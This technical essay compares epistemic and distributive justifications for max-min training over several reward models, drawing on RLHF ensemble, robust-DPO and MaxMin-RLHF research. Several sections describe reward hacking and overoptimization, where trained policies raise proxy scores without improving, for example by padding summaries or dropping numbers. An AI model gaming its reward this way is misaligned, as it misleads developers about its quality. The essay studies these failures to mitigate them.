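# Epistemic and distributive readings of max-min objectives over reward models

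## Max-min over reward models and the two questions it can answer

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's response to a prompt, and developers fit it to comparisons that people have made between responses. A max-min objective trains a system against several reward models at once by choosing the behaviour whose lowest score is highest. Researchers use this objective for two reasons. Some want to serve one target, such as the wishes of a single user, and train several reward models because any of them may be wrong. They maximise the lowest score as a precaution against those errors. Others want to serve several groups of people who disagree, so they train a reward model for each group and use max-min as an egalitarian rule that favours whichever group would otherwise do worst.

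Because the formula is the same either way, it is easy to confuse the two justifications. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of notes on planning under uncertainty, derives the max-min problem from a decision maker who does not know the true rewards, then remarks that the motivation is sometimes fairness, the wish to perform well in every scenario. The word "scenario" obscures a difference between the two motivations, since most scenarios never happen but every group of people exists.

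### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers begin with a reference model, a language model already tuned on example answers. Nobody can write down everything that would make its answers better, but people recognize a good answer far more easily than they define one (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). So annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

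The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these marks to scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of $y$. Then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, or about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Such a shift is harmless with one reward model but will cause problems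 with several.

Annotators often disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) observes that the standard procedure implicitly treats their differing answers as noisy estimates of a single true preference. But people may also hold different values, in which case, as Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting one reward model already settles a conflict among them. The data may not show whether a disagreement reflects noise or different values. Suppose half the annotators choose $y$ and half choose $y'$. Everyone may be indifferent, or the population may consist of two camps with strong and opposite preferences. If each annotator supplies a single comparison, the two populations produce the same data. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell them apart, given mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

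Once they have a reward model, developers train the policy against it. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible response a probability. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over prompts from a collection $D$ and over the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strong this penalty is. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over the policy's responses. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results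 to sum to one. If one response scores two points higher than another, this multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$.

Developers accept this trade-off because a reward model is only a proxy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can push a policy toward answers that are unlike the reward model's training data and score highly without being better.

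### The max-min formula and its index

Now let there be $K$ reward models, $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Each gives the policy a value of its own,

$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} J_k(\pi).$$

For every candidate policy, find the reward model under which its value is lowest; then choose the policy for which that lowest value is highest. Call the value it reaches $v$. The drift penalty is the same for every $k$, so it has no effect on which reward model is lowest for a given policy. (Some methods take the minimum separately for each response instead of for the policy as a whole. For a policy that always gives one fixed response, this makes no difference.)

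Every symbol except $k$ has a settled meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, separates the question of whose preferences a reward model represents from that of how reliably it can be estimated. $k$ can index possible answers to either question.

On the **epistemic reading**, the reward models are rival hypotheses about one target, and at most one of them is right. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum in this way. The motivation is pessimism, which means scoring a policy by a low estimate of its value that the data still allow. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) states the principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be."

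On the **distributive reading**, each reward model describes a different person or group, and the policy affects all of them. The minimum is the score of the worst-off group, the one whose reward model rates the current policy lowest. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes its max-min objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

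There is an equivalent way to write the formula that invites confusion between the two. The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average one can form from them, so

$$\min_k J_k(\pi) = \min_{\lambda}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k J_k(\pi),$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this form to find the max-min policy by searching over weights. These are adversarial weights: they are whatever makes the policy's weighted score as low as possible. They look like probabilities, and they also look like population shares. They are neither, since the optimization sets them without consulting anyone's beliefs or any census.

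### Three responses and two reward models

Take a single prompt, three fixed responses and no drift penalty. The last column weights model 1 by 0.9 and model 2 by 0.1.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.7 |

The max-min choice is B. Choosing at random among the three responses could not raise the minimum expected score, because no response scores above 4 under model 2. But B has the lowest score under model 1 and the lowest weighted average. It would have the highest average only if model 1 had a third of the weight or less. C would have the highest average if that weight were between a third and two fifths, and A would if it were above two fifths.

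The choice of B therefore doesn't depend on the 0.9, and would be the same at 0.99. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. In it, one policy does better than another by some amount on most preferences and worse by the same amount on a hard region of share $\varepsilon$. Averaging favours the first policy whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half, while the minimum favours the second however small $\varepsilon$ is. The paper treats this as a failure mode of averaging, which is natural if $\varepsilon$ is a share of people. But if $\varepsilon$ is a probability about one person, averaging amounts to taking a favourable bet, and calling that a failure needs further argument.

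The choice of B does depend on the zero point of each model's scale. Adding ten points to every score under model 2 changes none of its Bradley-Terry predictions, but the lowest scores for A, B and C become 9, 4 and 6, so A wins. Subtracting each model's lowest score from all its scores, a convention that Wang and colleagues report from earlier work, gives A (5, 0), B (0, 3) and C (2, 2), so C wins. Wang and colleagues warn that without some normalization, a reward model whose scores all lie below the others' will largely determine the policy. They instead subtract $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ from each model's scores. Adding a constant to a model's scores raises this quantity by the same amount, so the constant cancels.

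Any such convention makes the minimum well defined, but whether it makes the minimum meaningful depends on the reading. If the reward models are rival hypotheses about one person, their scales must agree on what counts as a good or bad outcome for that person. If they represent different groups, using a common scale means claiming something about how well off different people are relative to one another, which rescaling cannot establish. From here on, we assume that the scores in the table are comparable as they stand.

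**One user, two hypotheses.** Suppose the developer has 90% credence that model 1 describes the user and 10% that model 2 does. Response A then has an expected value of 8.2, and B has 4. Choosing B over A means a 90% chance of giving up five points and a 10% chance of gaining three, an expected loss of 4.2. The same person would bear either outcome, and might reasonably prefer to gamble on A.

A developer can defend B mainly by arguing that the 90% may not deserve trust. Training searches for high-scoring responses, so it tends to find ones that a reward model overrates, and a 9 found this way is more suspect than a 9 on a response picked at random. Pessimism reduces these overestimates but produces more underestimates. Whether that trade is worth 4.2 points depends on how reward models fail, which experiments can help to establish.

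The developer could also ask the user to choose between A and B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, model 1 predicts that the user will choose A about 99% of the time, and model 2 predicts that the user will choose B about 95% of the time. If the user chooses B, credence in model 2 rises from 10% to about 94%. If the user chooses A, credence in model 1 rises above 99%, and little reason for caution remains.

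Now suppose model 1 describes 90 people out of 100 and model 2 describes the other 10. Response A still averages 8.2, B still averages 4, and B is still the max-min choice. But nothing is uncertain anymore, and under A ten people are sure to get 1. Asking someone to compare A with B now reveals which group that person belongs to, but it doesn't remove the other group.

Utilitarian aggregation, which ranks options by the sum or average of people's utilities, favours A because moving from A to B takes a total of 450 points from the large group and gives 30 to the small one. The case for B is that the high scores of the ninety do not benefit the ten. A gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another in the way that a likely gain can make up for an unlikely loss within one life. This argument would hold even if both models were perfectly accurate.

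The objection to B also changes, from the developer being too timid on the user's behalf to ninety people having claims as well, each of whom loses more under B than each of the ten gains. The objection is stronger when B is compared with C. Under C, each of the ten would get one point less than under B, and each of the ninety would get two points more. The max-min objective still rules out C, and would do so even if the ninety were nine million.

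### What the guarantee covers

On both readings, a max-min policy guarantees that every $J_k$ is at least $v$. In the example $v$ is 4, so B scores at least 4 under both models. This guarantee is only a lower bound. A fourth response that scored 7 under model 1 and 4 under model 2 would tie with B, even though it would be better under one model and no worse under the other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that no alternative can beat a max-min policy under every model at once. Some max-min policies can still be improved under one model without scoring lower under any other, as B could be here. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total avoids this.

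On the epistemic reading, at most one of the two statements concerns anyone's real interests. If model 1 describes the user, a score of at least 4 under model 2 reflects wishes that nobody has. The developer secures both because they cannot tell which model describes the user. If neither does, the user's true value for B could be zero even though both statements hold. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022), a theoretical paper on learning from fixed data, explicitly requires that the set of hypotheses over which its pessimistic method takes the minimum contain the truth. The set must be large enough to do so with decent probability, but a larger set gives a weaker bound on the policy's shortfall.

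On the distributive reading, both statements are about real people, and both matter at once. Dropping model 2 would leave ten people with no floor, however well model 1 fits the rest. This reading also places stricter requirements on the reward models. One accurate hypothesis in the set is enough to protect a single user, even if all the others are badly wrong, but a floor for every group requires each group's reward model to be accurate about that group, or at least not to overstate how well the policy serves it.

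## Worst-case reward ensembles, where the models estimate one target

The case for caution on behalf of a single user depends on how reward models fail. One common failure is overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the policy's scores but its responses improve only for a while and then get worse. In October 2023, Coste and colleagues released the first study of whether a reward ensemble, meaning several reward models that estimate the same target, could prevent this in language models. Their models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but later methods still build on the design and its use of the ensemble's minimum score.

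### A gold reward model in place of the human

To observe overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of very many responses, and human ratings would cost too much. Coste and colleagues therefore used a method from earlier work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. It labels the training data and later scores the results. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models trained on its labels had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

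First, a small language model wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers kept one version of the data with these labels and made another with a quarter of them flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

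Write $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for the scores that the ensemble gives one response. The study compared three ways of combining them:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k).$$

The three rules are the mean, the worst case, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores. Response A from the earlier example, with scores of 9 and 1, has a mean of 5, a minimum of 1 and a variance of 16. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a value the study used, the third rule gives it $-3$, which is lower than either model's score.

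The researchers optimized against the combined score using best-of-$n$ sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score; they used values of $n$ up to 12,500. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself in small steps.

Under best-of-$n$, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% on the gold score with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean showed overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. Under PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a drift penalty with weight 0.01 eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which noticeably lowered performance.

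Much of this gain came from using five models instead of one. With noisy labels and the 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-$n$ responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time, against 58.3% for the minimum. Taking the minimum made more difference under PPO. With the smallest reward models, policies trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single-model policies, and those trained on the minimum won 57.9%, though the results varied by three or four points across the single models. The researchers could not have used error on held-out comparisons to pick a trustworthy model beforehand, because the reward model with the highest error escaped overoptimization while others with lower error did not.

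### What the minimum guarantees

Let $r^*$ be the true reward of a given response. Then $\min_i r_i \le r^*$ exactly when at least one $r_i \le r^*$, so the minimum overestimates the reward only if every member does. No member has to be accurate, and the member that avoids overestimating can differ from one response to another.

Coste and colleagues conclude more broadly that policy optimization will not overoptimize as long as one member does not overestimate. For this to hold, every response that training might reach must have at least one member that does not overestimate its reward. The policy's average minimum score is then a lower bound on its average true reward, though the bound may be loose. A single member that scores an excellent response too low gives it a low minimum, and each new member adds another chance of such an error.

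The condition also becomes harder to meet as the search covers more candidates. Suppose each of five members overestimates half of all responses, independently of the others. All five then overestimate one response in 32, or about 390 of 12,500 candidates, and choosing the candidate with the highest minimum tends to favour these. If the five members instead make identical errors, they all overestimate half of the candidates, and adding a sixth member with the same errors would not help.

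### Errors that every member shares

The five reward models in the 2023 experiment all started from the same pretrained language model, so they could easily share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. To give the models a common zero point, they added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

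The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. This diversity improved the ensembles. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, a still larger reward model judged the best of 64 summaries better than the untuned policy's summary 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining.

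The minimum did somewhat worse than the mean, at 86.8% and 88.3% for the two kinds of ensemble. It did slightly better only with the smallest reward models on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that it was generally worse than the other rules they tried.

Separate pretraining did not remove the errors that mattered most. The researchers identified five ways in which trained policies drifted far from anything in the preference data. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant answered in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of responses in the data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. A policy trained to write factually consistent summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of getting a number wrong.

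These ensembles used the mean, so the results do not test the minimum directly. However, policies trained on individual members drifted in the same directions. When every member rewards longer summaries, the minimum does too. The effect on lists is less clear. Only three of the five members pushed lists to about half of all answers, so taking the minimum might have reduced their use somewhat.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to where ensemble members disagree. Members differ over borderline cases that resemble their training data. Optimization moves the policy far from that data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, leaving no disagreement for a developer to detect.

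Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. Write each score as true quality plus an error, $r_i = q + e_i$. Now add any amount $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from every error:

$$r_i = (q + h) + (e_i - h).$$

The scores stay the same. In the full proof, $h$ can vary from response to response, provided it averages to zero for each prompt. If five models all score a response at 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five scores may be five points too high. Telling these cases apart requires either outside evidence, such as a human check or a verified answer, or an assumption about the errors.

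In their audit of real reward models, they also estimated that averaging four models reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have. In another test, five reward models each scored 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest minimum score was correct 10.8% of the time and the one with the highest mean score 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of items, so this is weak evidence about stronger systems.

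### Softer minimums

One response to these problems is to rely less on the minimum. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, start from a "golden" reward function $r^*$ that nobody can access. The developer has a best estimate of it, the nominal reward $\hat r$, and an uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$ of other candidates. Training maximizes a mixture:

$$\lambda\, J_{\hat r}(\pi) + (1-\lambda) \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J_r(\pi),$$

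where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's value under reward function $r$, including the drift penalty, and $\lambda$ now sets the weight on the nominal reward. At $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary training, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is pure max-min. The candidates come from one reward model with five output heads, each trained on a fifth of the data. Every head reports a score and a measure of its own uncertainty, and the most confident head supplies the nominal reward.

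Yan and colleagues object to the pure minimum because it can produce mediocre results everywhere and because its value depends on getting the uncertainty set right. Their experiments support using some pessimism more than they support this objection. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on 16 benchmarks. After 800 steps, ordinary training had lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 33.2% to 31.5%, while the mixture with $\lambda = 0.4$ had raised it to 36.2% and the pure minimum had raised it to 35.7%. Across all 16 benchmarks, this mixture and the pure minimum each won seven and tied on two. The mixture had a clearer advantage after 200 steps, when it led on eleven.

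In the same study, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The researchers suggest that scoring an answer too low is less harmful than scoring it too high because most prompts have many good answers. A policy that wrongly avoids one can still find another, whereas a policy that pursues a bad answer keeps getting worse. This argument is about what happens when a policy optimizes for one target, and it would justify using the minimum even for a developer with no special aversion to risk.

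Hahami and colleagues soften the minimum differently. They imagine an adversary who can shift the developer's beliefs toward lower rewards but pays for each shift. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the developer's beliefs about the reward of a response and $\tau$ sets the adversary's cost. As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\tau$ shrinks toward zero, it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty appears as an approximation that is exact when the beliefs follow a bell curve. Applied to two sharply different scores it can go badly wrong, which is how response A ended up at $-3$.

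For the developer with 90% credence in model 1, response A ranks first at $\tau = 10$, with a score of 7.8. At $\tau = 1$, A falls to 3.3, while B scores 4.0 and C scores 4.9. B wins only when $\tau$ drops below about 0.43. A moderately pessimistic developer would therefore choose C, the response that max-min rules out.

### Putting the truth in the uncertainty set

An ensemble of five seeds comes with no assurance that the truth lies anywhere among its members. Some recent methods build the set so that it probably does. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They give each response an interval around its estimated reward:

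$$|r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \le \kappa(x,y).$$

The radius $\kappa$ is larger for responses that annotators have rarely compared with others. The true reward lies within the intervals with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the developer chooses $\delta$, if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards are bounded, and a chain of comparisons links all the responses to a prompt. The worst case is then $\hat r - \kappa$, and maximizing it gives a lower bound on true performance.

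The evidence that this helps in practice is limited. In a small simulated grid world, the method's return was 0.609, compared with 0.570 for ordinary DPO, and it broke 73% fewer constraints. On a language model with half a billion parameters, accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58% with a simplified version of the method.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, return to ensembles but give each member a separate portion of the data. Their method, released in February 2026 and known as PEPO, trains $L$ policies and combines them by

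$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_{\ell \le L}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The factor $e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$ puts the members on a common scale for each prompt. A response then gets the lowest weight that any member assigns it, so the combined policy favours responses on which the members agree.

PEPO's guarantee assumes a "ground truth" reward function $r^*$ that generates every label in the data. With enough members, the ensemble with high probability does not overestimate how far a response's reward exceeds the average in the data. PEPO can therefore compete with any policy whose usual responses the data cover well. Ordinary DPO needs data covering all possible responses for a comparable guarantee.

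For just 100 prompts with 10 possible responses each, the theorem's formula requires 43 ensemble members at 95% confidence. In the experiments, two or three were enough to stop the decline that ordinary DPO showed after its first few passes through the data. PEPO's responses beat those of the initial Llama model 76.1% of the time, against 70.7% for the better of two rival pessimistic methods. On two of the models, adding more members worsened results because each member was trained on less data. The practical success therefore does not come from meeting the theorem's condition. The proof also treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, whereas the real members are small modifications of one pretrained model and can all inherit its errors.

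*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the ensemble with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set intervals with a chosen coverage rate. Standard conformal guarantees apply to new cases that resemble the held-out ones, but training a policy produces cases that don't, so shared extrapolation is hard to avoid here too.

### One gold reward and many annotators

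None of these experiments could have detected unfair treatment of a group. The gold model in the 2023 study has one set of preferences. Later evaluations used a larger reward model, benchmarks with fixed answers, or an overall win rate, none of which records who gained or lost. Coste and colleagues simulated disagreement between annotators by flipping labels at random, which makes every dissenting label a mistake. Yan and colleagues found that expert and outside annotators agreed on 70% of 209 comparisons, and they list such disagreement as one reason reward models are imperfect.

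Suppose instead that the disagreement reflects different values: 60% of people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ by three points, and 40% prefer $y'$ to $y$ by three points. In the pooled data $y$ wins about 59% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 0.37 points under the Bradley-Terry model. Given enough data, reward models trained with different seeds or on separate random portions will all settle near 0.37, and an interval with a radius like that of Ahmed and colleagues will shrink around the same value. No member of the ensemble will give the lead of $-3$ that describes the 40%, so taking the minimum over its members cannot protect them.

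## MaxMin-RLHF, where the models stand for groups that disagree

Reward models all trained on the same pooled data cannot recover the views of the 40%, but a separate reward model for each group can. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) therefore sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to raise the lowest score those models give.

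### How pooled data average the groups

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators choose $y$ over $y'$, and a reward model predicts that a share $q$ will. Its expected loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q=p$. Training therefore pushes the reward model toward the overall frequency of each choice, and with several groups that frequency is an average:

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

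Here $p_u$ is the probability that a member of group $u$ chooses $y$, and $\eta_u$ is the share of comparisons from group $u$. The weights $\eta_u$ follow from who labelled the data, so nobody has to set them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a policy trained on pooled labels as optimizing an implicit aggregation rule.

That rule takes an average, but it is not utilitarian. About 99% of the ninety people whom model 1 describes choose response A over B, as do about 5% of the ten whom model 2 describes. Together they choose A about 90% of the time, which implies a lead of 2.2 points, whereas averaging the leads over all hundred people gives 4.2. Pooling averages probabilities, which cannot go above one, so very strong preferences count for little more than fairly strong ones.

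This can reverse a ranking. If 60% of people prefer $y$ by three points and 40% prefer $y'$ by six, $y$ wins 57% of comparisons and gets the higher pooled score, although $y'$ has the higher average score.

A single reward model may not even be able to match the pooled frequencies. The same hundred people choose A over C 87% of the time, a lead of 1.9 points, and C over B 82% of the time, a lead of 1.5. Any set of scores that matched both would put A 3.4 points above B, but the direct comparison gives a lead of 2.2, so training can only produce a compromise among the three.

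### What a group loses

To measure the harm to a group, Chakraborty and colleagues compare the policy trained on the pooled reward, $\pi_{\text{pool}}$, with the policy that would be best for group $u$ alone, $\pi_u$. The alignment gap is the difference in value to the group, $J_u(\pi_u)-J_u(\pi_{\text{pool}})$. Their main theorem states that

$$J_u(\pi_u)-J_u(\pi_{\text{pool}})\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\beta^2}\sum_k \eta_k\,d(u,k).$$

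The distance $d(u,k)$ measures how differently groups $u$ and $k$ choose. For one pair of responses, it is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. $C$ collects constants that would be hard to measure in a real language model, so the bound is more useful for its direction than its size.

A group has more to lose if its preferences are unusual or its share of the data is small. In the choice between A and B, the two groups are about 0.95 apart, and the sum is 0.85 for the group of ten and 0.09 for the group of ninety. A larger $\beta$ lowers the bound because a strong drift penalty keeps every policy close to the reference model.

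With three or more groups, the inequality can fail. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite preferences and a third is indifferent. The opposite preferences cancel out in the pooled data, so the indifferent group gets exactly the reward model it would have had alone. Its gap is zero, but the sum is positive. The proof in the appendix excludes such cases by requiring that group $u$ be the one that differs most from some other group. The result therefore covers groups at the edge of a population but not necessarily those in the middle.

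If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can match both, however many reward models went into training it. The limit is therefore not specific to training with a single reward model, although Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result for such training. The gap equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the trained policy from $\pi_u$, which follows from the formula for the best policy in the first section.

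Take the population in which 60% prefer $y$ by three points and 40% prefer $y'$ by three. Let $\beta=1$, let the reference model choose each response half the time, and let each group's two scores be 1.5 and $-1.5$. Training on the pooled reward gives $y$ a probability of 59%, and the gaps are 0.60 for the majority and 1.14 for the minority. The max-min policy gives $y$ a probability of 50%, which makes the gaps equal at 0.86 but doesn't remove them.

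### Sorting annotators and training for the worst-off group

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can fit the group reward models directly. Often they do not know, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with a version of expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to the guesses. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one pretrained reward model for each. The algorithm then assigns every annotator $h$ to the reward model that best predicts that annotator's choices:

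$$u(h)=\arg\max_u \prod_{(x,y,y')\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y)-r_u(x,y')\big),$$

where $D_h$ holds the annotator's comparisons and $y$ is the response they chose. Suppose an annotator has made four choices. If one reward model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, their product is 0.30. If another gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the product is 0.03, and the annotator joins the first model's group. Once everyone has a group, the algorithm retrains each reward model on its own group's comparisons. It repeats both steps until it meets a convergence criterion.

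These clusters need not match any social group. Treating them as groups also assumes that annotators disagree because their values differ. If twenty annotators misunderstood the instructions in the same way, the algorithm could give them their own reward model, and the policy would then have to account for their mistaken ratings.

In each round of policy training, the algorithm estimates the current policy's value under each group's reward model and finds the worst-off group, which presupposes that the groups' scores are comparable. It then makes one PPO update using only that group's reward. As long as the same group remains worst off, the other groups' rewards don't affect the updates. If an update lifts that group above another, the next update uses the new worst-off group's reward. Over many rounds, the share of updates that each group receives acts much like its adversarial weight.

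Wang and colleagues criticize this procedure for needing several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and report that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### An egalitarian reason for the minimum

Chakraborty and colleagues take their max-min objective from the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, a standard work on social choice theory, and state it as maximizing "the minimum utility of all individuals." They do not present the minimum as a precaution against inaccurate reward models.

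MaxMin-RLHF illustrates the rule with a robot that delivers goods on a grid of 16 squares. Two groups live on different squares, and each benefits only if the robot visits. If the robot skips either group, the lowest score is zero, so the max-min policy visits both, even if one group benefits far more than the other. The robot can fully serve both groups here, but the rule is harder to defend when helping one group means hurting another, as in the choice between B and C.

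MaxMin-RLHF also applies a rule about individuals to groups. A group's reward model describes what its members tend to choose, so a member with unusual preferences can do very badly while the group's score looks fine. Splitting the population into more groups brings the method closer to the rule about individuals but leaves less data for each reward model.

Later in the same paper, Chakraborty and colleagues show that their objective is also a case of distributionally robust optimization, which maximizes the worst result over an uncertainty set. Their set contains every weighted mixture of the groups' rewards, and including the mixtures leaves the minimum unchanged. The equivalence holds even if nothing about the groups is uncertain, and it lets researchers reuse algorithms and proofs. The reason for protecting the worst-off group still has to come from Sen's rule.

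*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats uncertainty about each party's reward separately from disagreement between parties. It first builds a confidence set for each party's reward, to allow for limited data, and then combines the parties' pessimistic values using an average, an egalitarian minimum, or Nash welfare, which is a compromise between the first two. The error bounds shrink with more data at the same rate under all three, so the choice among them depends mainly on the social criterion and is not settled by the difficulty of learning the rewards.

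### Film reviews and simulated annotators

The small experiment in the 2024 paper used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A majority supplying 80% of the preference data wanted positive sentiment, and the minority supplying the rest wanted brevity. The researchers generated these preferences automatically, using a sentiment classifier for the majority and response length for the minority. Training on one pooled reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

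The two groups barely disagreed, however, because the majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment. A short, positive review suited both. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can account for a minority's preferences, but not how it handles conflicting ones. A single reward model also doesn't always neglect brevity. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar task on a newer model with 3 billion parameters, their single reward model neglected sentiment instead.

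For the larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. Each of three datasets had two groups with opposing preferences. In P1, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. P2 contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and P3 contrasted friendly answers with unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated annotators, 30 of them for training. After four rounds, the clustering algorithm had sorted every annotator into the correct group, though giving GPT-4 such starkly opposed instructions makes the task easier than it would be with real people.

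The researchers then varied the ratio of the P1 groups and trained a single reward model on each mixture. Accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 0.704 at 1:1 to 0.488 at 2:1, 0.452 at 6:1 and 0.42 at 10:1. The last three figures are worse than chance. Accuracy for the majority rose from 0.668 to 0.716. Most of the drop in minority accuracy occurred between 1:1 and 2:1, so a group can lose its influence without being tiny.

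In the final test, GPT-4 judged the trained policies against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained policy won.

| Group and its preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1A, elementary level | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1B, PhD level | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2A, concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
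| P2B, informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3A, friendly | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3B, unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

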